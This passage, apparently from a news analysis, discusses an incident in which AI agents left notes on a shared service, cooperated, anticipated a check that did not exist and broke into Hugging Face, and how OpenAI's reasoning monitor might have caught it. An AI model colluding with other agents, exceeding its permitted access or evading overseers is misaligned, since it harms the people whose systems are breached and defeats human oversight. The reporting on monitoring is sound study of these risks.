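An overseer could have anticipated most of the individual tricks, but anticipating the attack would have required knowing that many exercises were impossible, that the agents could leave notes on a shared service, that they had learned to cooperate, and that they would expect a check that didn't exist.

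The attack was easier to detect than to foresee, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads models' reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI expanded that system after the incident, when it already knew what to look for.
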